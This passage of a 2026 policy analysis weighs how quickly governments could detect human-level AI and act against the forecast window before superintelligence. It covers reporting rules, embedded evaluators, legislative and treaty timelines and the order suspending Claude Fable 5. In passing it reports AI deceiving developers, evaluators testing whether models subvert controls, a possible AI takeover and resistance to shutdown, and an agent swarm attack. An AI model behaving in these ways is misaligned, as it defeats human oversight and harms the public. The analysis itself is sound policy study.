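| SB 53, internal use | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | Covered | Possibly a capability |
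| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Probably covered | An accident |
| EU, large models | Training compute that has reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks | Covered only if meant for the EU market | The size of a training run |
| EU, serious incidents | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Mostly not covered | An accident |

None of these rules requires a company to report promptly that a model has reached a given level of ability. California and the EU require companies to describe the risks of new models, but these descriptions are due around the time of release. California's quarterly summary is the required report most likely to reveal human-level AI, because it covers internal use. A company that reached the threshold just after sending one summary might not mention it until the next, three months later, and would have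 to mention it then only if the company's own risk assessment did.

The incident rules also cover less than they appear to. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators may fall outside both categories.

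A short deadline helps less than one might expect, because it runs from when the company discovers the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the incident at some point in August, and the notice came 84 days after the event. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, the notice would have been due between 16 August and 15 September, or 59 to 89 days after the event. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made that 47 to 77 days, and under either deadline most of the time would have passed before OpenAI knew about the incident.

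OpenAI has asked for a change that would address this. According to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026), the company wants SB 53 amended to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues OpenAI may already have broken the law's existing requirements by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for the danger of losing control of its models.

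### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators working inside a company could learn of a new ability at about the same time as its staff. Until recently, evaluators worked largely on terms that gave companies the final say over what they published. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic could have vetoed an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing from it. That review relied only on the company's internal report.

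On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic was first to act, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with access similar to that of employees. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio,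 a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and plans to test its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

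This is less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further rule that Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he reads it as a retreat from the September pledge. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for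 such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Whether evaluators detect human-level AI depends as much on what they assess as on what they can access. OpenAI's assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, that is, whether models misbehave and whether the company would catch them. An evaluator could assess both well without asking whether a model had matched the company's best researchers. METR has studied that question at Anthropic, though McCandlish says the November investigation began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

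Governments may also find out later than outside evaluators do. If evaluators publish only at the end of an assessment, a government that waits for the report could be four months behind in Apollo's case, plus the time OpenAI takes to review the text. Requiring evaluators to tell a named official as soon as they suspect that a model has crossed a threshold would remove most of that delay. Officials could also receive the evidence that companies redact from public reports.

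### Compute reporting and whistleblowers

Of the three sets of rules, only the EU's rule on large training runs can give advance notice. Companies plan the computing power for a big run before it starts, so they often know that the run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP long before the model exists. But outsiders learn little from the notice about what the model will be able to do. A run needs to be only two and a half times as large as DeepSeek-R1's to qualify, and better software on the same chips would not trigger a notice.

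Reports on how companies use their chips would be more informative. A regulator with monthly figures would have seen the hundredfold rise in OpenAI's use of coding AI while it was happening. The figures would not prove that AI had reached any threshold, but officials could use them to decide which company to inspect.

Employees can also warn an authority before their company does. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously within the company. The law does not list outside evaluators among those to whom staff can make a protected report.

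OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, whatever the reason for the firings, an evaluator who depends on staff to point out what the official documents leave out would learn of a new capability later, or only when the company chose to mention it.

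## How long legislatures, regulators and treaty bodies take to act

The response time begins when an authority learns that a company has crossed a threshold. Officials then have to decide to act, adopt a measure, wait out any transition period and make the company comply. Public records usually give the date of the first formal step (such as a bill or a draft treaty) and the date the measure takes effect. They rarely show how long officials deliberated before the first step, so the response time is usually longer than the gap between those dates.

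### New laws on AI

The table counts months from the first formal step to the date in the third column, rounded to the nearest month.

| Measure | First formal step | Takes effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 |
| EU AI Act, power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, duties for listed high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
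| EU amendment that postponed those duties | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| The same, counted from the vetoed SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois's SB 315, safety audits | Signed July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 from signature |

The EU took 39 months to turn the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act into law. The Commission then had to wait another 24 months before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Passing the law took so long partly because the technology changed. The proposal had no rules for these models, and legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The 24-month wait was a deliberate transition period, which an emergency law could shorten or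 leave out.

Some of that transition time is hard to avoid because a law has little effect until someone can apply it. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gives August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

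The EU passed that postponement in only eight months, and it came into force six days before the first of the duties would have applied. Legislators had a fixed deadline and were mostly relieving companies of work. A law that stopped companies from developing their most valuable product would meet far more resistance.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a large model down completely, while SB 53 requires them to publish their safety plans and report incidents. California took nearly two years to get a law in force, and that law was weaker than the bill its legislature had first passed.

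New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction. The governor took another six months to sign it, after negotiating changes, and it takes effect a year after that. Illinois's audit requirement also starts well over a year after signing. These laws are evidence of how quickly legislators can regulate AI companies, but only indirect evidence of how quickly they could stop companies from developing more capable models, because none of the laws prohibits that.

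### Bills in the US Congress

The US Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September. Several other bills would let the government block or shut down dangerous models without banning superintelligence outright.

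The most detailed shutdown power is in the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Four months later it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

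According to that article, the bill covers a system only if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore not cover a new model that a company used only for its own research, however capable the model was.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with AI that improves itself. The bill would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models improve or how much the developer puts into building them.

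The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later. Even if the new Congress passed it on its first day in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Until then, the government could rely on the emergency power, but only if officials knew when to use it.

Congress is very unlikely to pass the pending bills before its present term ends. Any that have not become law by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump opposes broad regulation of AI, and overriding his veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats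 would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Regulators with existing powers can act much faster. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank,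 both were off by midnight.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. It did so after Anthropic made security commitments, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

The US Commerce Department cut off access to an AI model by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the draft rule and public comment that ordinary regulation requires (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Congress passed the underlying statute in 2018. According to Just Security, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI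 model.

The few hours between the letter and the shutdown don't include the time the government took to decide. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner of both sides showed officials a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and wrote the letter after the company refused. Anthropic says the method exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

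The legal basis for the order is weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to all foreigners. Export law also covers the release of technology, but a person who sends a question to a model sees only the answer. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers and so extract some of the technology. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

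Anthropic complied with the order first and argued afterwards, so its weak legal basis did not delay the shutdown. That weakness might matter more in a longer dispute, because a company facing the loss of its main business would have a strong reason to ask a court to suspend the order.

The order was also easy to carry out because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Commerce could not have withdrawn a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The R Street Institute similarly argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint.

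### Other fast action

After a fault at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' data on 20 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority already had the power to do this under the EU's data protection law. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March and restored it four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls.

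Air safety regulators also have standing powers. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash. China had grounded it on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. But the first crash had happened 135 days before the US grounding. In December 2018, the US regulator estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and it still let the aircraft fly until after the second crash.

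Legislatures can move nearly as fast in a crisis:

| Action | Clock starts | Legal basis | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 withdrawn, 2026 | Commerce's letter | Existing export controls | Under 7 hours |
| Boeing 737 MAX grounded in the US, 2019 | Second crash | Existing air safety law | 3 days |
| ChatGPT blocked in Italy, 2023 | Data leak | Existing data protection law | 11 days |
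| US coronavirus relief (CARES Act), 2020 | National emergency declared | New statute | 14 days |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Collapse of Lehman Brothers | New statute | 18 days |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | September 11 attacks | New statute | 45 days |

The times for the three statutes run to the president's signature. Each followed an obvious crisis. Even then, the House of Representatives rejected the first version of the bank rescue, and share prices fell sharply before members passed a revised one four days later. Having text prepared in advance also helps legislatures act quickly. The Justice Department had been asking for some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers for years, so officials did not have to devise them in six weeks.

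England's first lockdown is a better model for a ban than the 2008 and 2020 statutes, because it closed thousands of businesses, while the statutes mostly gave companies and households money. Ministers announced the lockdown on 23 March 2020 and made it legally enforceable on 26 March, through regulations under a 1984 public health act. Parliament debated the regulations only after they had taken effect.

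Measures that officials adopt quickly may also have gaps. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China through an interim rule, which Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) compares with the Fable order. Parts of the rule took effect the day it was issued, but Chinese AI developers found that they could still rent the restricted chips in data centres in other countries. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce issued a rule on such rentals on 16 November 2026, 49 months after the original controls. A hurried ban on AI development could leave similar gaps, and developers would have strong reasons to look for them.

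### Treaties

No single government can stop developers everywhere, so a lasting ban would probably need an agreement between at least the United States and China. The table shows how long four well-known treaties took, counted from the start of formal talks or, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the first US draft.

| Treaty | Start | Time to signature | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
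| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 4 years 9 months | 4 years 11 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | 2 years 10 months | 4 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | 12 years 10 months | 17 years 1 month |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | 9½ months | 2 years 1 month |

Verification accounts for much of the difference in how long treaties take to negotiate. The test ban talks stalled for years over how to inspect for underground explosions. In July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to leave underground tests out, and they finished the text in ten days. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to work out how to inspect an entire civilian industry. An agreement on AI would need to let each side check the other's data centres, so it may resemble the Convention more than the test ban.

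How long a treaty takes to enter into force after signature depends largely on how many countries must ratify it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed ratification only by its three original parties and was in force two months after they signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and then another 180 days. A treaty between two or three AI powers could avoid most of this delay, though the US Senate would still have to approve it by a two-thirds vote.

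The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging case, but the time it took could be counted from much earlier than the start of negotiations. Chemists warned of the damage in 1974, and governments signed a framework convention in 1985, before negotiating the protocol. The first limits on consumption applied from July 1989, fifteen years after the warning.

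The United Nations Security Council can bind every member state without waiting for ratification. It adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, and required all states to freeze terrorists' assets and make financing terrorism a crime. All five permanent members, any of which could have vetoed it, supported it. States then had to write the requirements into their own laws, which took some of them years.

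The Council moved much more slowly on Iran. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to report Iran to the Council in February 2006, nearly three and a half years later, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. In the meantime, inspectors investigated, European governments negotiated with Iran, and the major powers disagreed about what to do. The sanctions did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. The Iranian case is more like a dispute over AI than the 2001 resolution is, because the evidence was technical and the accused state insisted that its programme was peaceful.

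### What governments have agreed by December 2026

The main federal measure on AI safety in the United States is the White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary document that leaves open whether Congress should "over time" make its promises law.

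The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these deadlines, the standards will be in place about four months after the accord was signed. That is faster than any of the state laws, but nobody can enforce the accord.

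Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by early February. Senator Mark Warner complains in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody yet knows what authority its leader will have, or whether his job will include reviewing the most advanced models.

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to open a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI, with the next round in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two governments will also speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel could help each government learn sooner of a danger in the other's territory, but the agreement doesn't oblige either side to stop anything.

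In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Before the November talks, an investor quoted in the same article asked whether the two sides had defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

The binding rules that governments issued or began to apply between October and December are narrower. The US rule on rented chips applies to Chinese developers. In the EU, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. When the ban took effect, the Commission had only draft guidelines on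 it, which are open for comment until January.

The EU ban was part of the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, so it took effect about a year after the Commission proposed that amendment. The EU can therefore ban a type of AI system fairly quickly when the harm is obvious and few respectable companies want to sell the system.

### Whether any authority could stop a training run

No authority in the United States or the EU has a clear legal power to order a developer to stop training a model because the model might become too capable, though several have powers that could interrupt or discourage training.

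The European Commission comes closest on paper. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to the German news report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (KIberblick, 2026). But the AI Act does not cover research and development on a model before it reaches the EU market. If the Commission threatened to shut an American company out of Europe, the company might stop training, but it could also give up its European sales and carry on.

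Officials also need time to use a new power. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Before the office could restrict a model, it would have to study the answers and possibly run its own tests on the model.

Data protection authorities have already interrupted AI training, though only on particular data. In July 2024, Brazil's authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, with immediate effect. A month later, Ireland's authority went to court over the social network X's use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend that use. A developer can comply with such an order by removing the data and can continue training on the rest.

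The US government could send another export control letter. If the letter restricted a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the developer would have to keep foreign employees without permanent residence from accessing them. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The restriction would probably slow a company that relies on foreign staff, but its other employees could continue the training run.

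Other federal powers are even less certain. The president can restrict transactions in response to a foreign threat, but according to the Harvard Law Review essay, this power is a weaker basis for the Fable order than export law, partly because Congress exempted "informational materials" from it. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to order companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Nobody has tested whether the Act would allow a president to forbid a training run. A court could also order a company to stop, for example in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, but the state would first have to persuade a judge that the company was breaking an existing law.

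Informal pressure may work sooner than any of these. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. After the order against Anthropic, a company would have reason to take such a request seriously. Companies have also paused some training voluntarily, but authorities can't rely on that.

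China's government could probably stop a Chinese developer within days, regardless of its AI rules. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the record stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Neither China nor the United States can give orders to the other's developers, and each would hesitate to stop its own companies while the other's continued.

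### Why past cases may mislead

The first table contains only laws that passed, which makes legislation look faster and more reliable than it is. If one of five similar bills takes effect after 12 months, another after 24, and the other three never do, the successful bills take 18 months on average, but a new bill will most likely never take effect. In the US Congress, only a few bills in a hundred become law. Treaties can also stall. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

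Governments may act faster on an urgent threat than they did on the EU AI Act or SB 53. Most legislators who worked on those laws did not believe they had only months to act. They consulted industry, negotiated exceptions and gave companies time to prepare, and in an emergency they could skip much of this.

Famous emergencies are unrepresentative too, because people remember the ones in which governments acted. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, most Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers. Although the crisis was highly visible, a determined minority opposed a bill to expand the checks, and the Senate blocked it four months after the shooting. AI companies and their investors could organise similar opposition to a ban.

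Emergency responses also look faster when the count starts late. The US grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, but four and a half months after the first. The CARES Act became law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, but more than nine weeks after the first confirmed US case of Covid-19. In both cases, governments had warning and waited until the harm was undeniable. A test result showing human-level AI would give an authority the same kind of warning, and governments have often gone months without acting on such warnings.

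The most useful precedents would be the rare cases in which governments prohibited a technology before it had hurt anyone, such as human cloning. After scientists announced the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, President Clinton banned federal funding for cloning people within two weeks. Congress debated a full ban for years but never passed one. The British government believed its existing rules on embryo research covered cloning, until a court ruled in November 2001 that they did not. Hardly anyone in Britain stood to lose money from a ban on reproductive cloning, and Parliament passed one less than three weeks after the ruling.

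## Comparing the window with the time governments need

Forecasts of the window range from a few months to more than ten years, and official responses have taken from a few hours to seventeen years. Some responses would therefore fit within some of the forecast windows, even with the detection lag added.

### Which responses arrive in time

The grid below uses a detection lag of four months throughout. That is close to the 113-day lag in METR's review of Anthropic. The response times are typical values from the record:

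- An order under existing powers takes one month. Most of that is deliberation, since a company can comply within hours.
- An emergency statute takes two months, slightly longer than the USA PATRIOT Act took.
- An ordinary statute takes two years, about as long as California needed from its first AI safety bill to a law in force.
- A treaty takes five years, close to the times for the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

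| Response | Lag plus response | 4-month window | 1-year window | 3-year window | 10-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order under existing powers | 5 months | 1 month late | 7 months to spare | 31 months to spare | 115 months to spare |
| Emergency statute | 6 months | 2 months late | 6 months to spare | 30 months to spare | 114 months to spare |
| Ordinary statute | 28 months | 24 months late | 16 months late | 8 months to spare | 92 months to spare |
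| Treaty | 64 months | 60 months late | 52 months late | 28 months late | 56 months to spare |

No response arrives within a four-month window, but the order is only a month late. If evaluators inside the company told an official within two months, the order would arrive a month before the window closed. The treaty is five years late, so faster detection would not bring it within the window.

A three-year window is long enough for an ordinary statute only if legislators act as fast as California's did. The EU AI Act took 39 months to become law, so with the same detection lag it would have been seven months late. The time treaties take varies even more. One negotiated as fast as the Montreal Protocol would fit into three years, but one as slow as the Chemical Weapons Convention would not fit into ten.

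The top row assumes that an authority can order developers to stop training, but no authority in the United States or the EU clearly has that power. A legislature would first have to grant it, and unless it did so before the window opened, the order would take as long as passing a statute.

Even if the order takes effect before superintelligence, that may not be enough. In a one-year window, it takes effect five months after AI reaches human level, and by then the company may be using much more capable systems. If human-level AI could already disempower humanity, as Davidson thinks likely, those five months are dangerous too.

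### From single windows to probabilities

Nobody knows which of the grid's four windows applies, but a forecast can give each length a probability. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three. By that forecast, a response that takes one year would be finished before superintelligence arrived in 70% of cases, and a three-year response in 40%.

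Those figures make a timely government response look more feasible than it is, because they count from the arrival of the automated coder, which Lifland expects well before human-level AI, and leave out the detection lag.

A rough correction is possible with his other estimates. His median for the whole takeoff was two years, his 80th percentile was about ten, and his median for the part before AI matches top experts was 1.25 years. Suppose that AI always reaches human level five eighths of the way through (1.25 ÷ 2). The window is then three eighths of the takeoff, and it lasts more than a year only if the takeoff lasts more than two years and eight months. Interpolating between Lifland's figures gives that a probability of 43%. The other entries follow in the same way:

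| When the clock starts | One-year response in time | Three-year response in time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, no detection lag | 70% | 40% |
| Automated coder, four-month lag | 63% | 39% |
| Human-level AI, no detection lag | 43% | 26% |
| Human-level AI, four-month lag | 38% | 23% |

The starting point matters much more than the detection lag. A government that needs a year to respond has a 63% chance of success if it starts when the automated coder arrives, but 38% if it waits for human-level AI. The real figures will vary from case to case, so the table is only a guide to the size of the effect.

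Lifland's figures are also a year old. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. On that estimate, a bill introduced in December 2026 that took two years to come into force would have a roughly even chance of taking effect at least a year after the window opened.

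### The argument that a late ban comes too late

Anthropic's chief executive compares political institutions with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses the comparison to describe how slowly governments move next to AI. The same worry leads to an argument against any ban that takes effect only at superintelligence:

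1. Such a ban gives officials no power to act until a company has built superintelligence or is about to.
2. Superintelligence follows human-level AI within about a year.
3. Governments need more than a year to notice, decide and enforce.
4. Once superintelligence exists, nobody can reliably undo it.

If all four premises are true, the ban can't prevent what it prohibits.

How much the length of the window matters to the argument depends on what triggers the ban. If the ban takes effect only once superintelligence exists, the length is irrelevant, because even an immediate response would come too late to prevent it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would apply earlier because it prohibits development. But on Mowshowitz's narrow reading, officials might recognise a prohibited action only weeks before superintelligence arrived.

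Superintelligence could plausibly follow human-level AI within a year, but this is far from established. The rough calculation above gives it a 57% chance on Lifland's view. Davidson and Houlden's model gives results ranging from a few months to a stall, depending on inputs nobody has measured. Most AI researchers surveyed expect it to take decades.

Governments are slow to pass ordinary statutes and agree on treaties. They can adopt emergency measures quickly, though many officials doubt that advanced AI is an emergency.

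Whether anyone could switch off a superintelligence depends on where it runs and whether it resists. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 within hours, and a company could do the same to a more capable system that ran only on its own computers and didn't resist. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds, because AI could have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Others think the risk is much lower, but officials would not know in advance whether a particular system would resist. Even after a shutdown, the company and anyone who had stolen its methods could build another system.

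The argument therefore works well against a ban that takes effect only once superintelligence exists. It is weaker against one triggered by human-level AI, because whether governments could act in time would then depend on the length of the window and on whether officials have an emergency power ready.

### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that bottlenecks will make the window long. Shortages of computing power, slow training runs or ideas that get harder to find could stretch it to a decade, and governments might then have time to agree on even a treaty. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR recently found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent progress from accelerating further, but this finding is hard to judge because the company redacted the analysis behind it.

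A good case for a long window doesn't justify a late trigger for government action. Lifland told AXRP that slow takeoffs are plausible but feel less pressing to him, because people can still deal with them later. Preparing for a one-year window wastes some effort if the window turns out to last ten years, but a government that plans for ten years and gets one has no second chance to prepare.

Visible harm might also make governments act faster, as it did after the September 11 attacks and in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partially tests this idea. It led to a voluntary accord in September, but more than four months after the attack, Congress had passed no law in response. Amodei (2026) observes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

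He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Harm on that scale would probably produce emergency laws. But it would come between March and September 2027, the year Lifland and colleagues expect AI to become able to do all AI research. Governments might therefore have little time left to respond when the emergency began.

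Supporters of a ban can answer that a prohibition on *development* binds companies before they reach superintelligence, which is true if the law names activities that officials can inspect. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, regulates training runs by size. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei instead proposes a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. He aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

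Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that power but doubts that officials could avoid disputed judgement calls, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz raises a similar concern about the proposal for compulsory risk reports. He argues that a company could satisfy the letter of the rule without revealing much.

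The most practical reply is that legislators can write the powers and triggers in advance. Fist, Khan and colleagues take this approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. They propose that the government specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They warn that this will be impossible without preparation now. The reply therefore accepts much of the original argument, because a late trigger can work only if the slow part of the response is finished before it fires.

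### How much time a slowdown adds

The length of the window depends partly on what governments and companies do. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume development at full speed, so a restriction that slowed research would postpone superintelligence and give governments more time to put slower measures in place.

Companies slowed some of their own work in 2026:

| Company | What it paused | How long |
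|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | About two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
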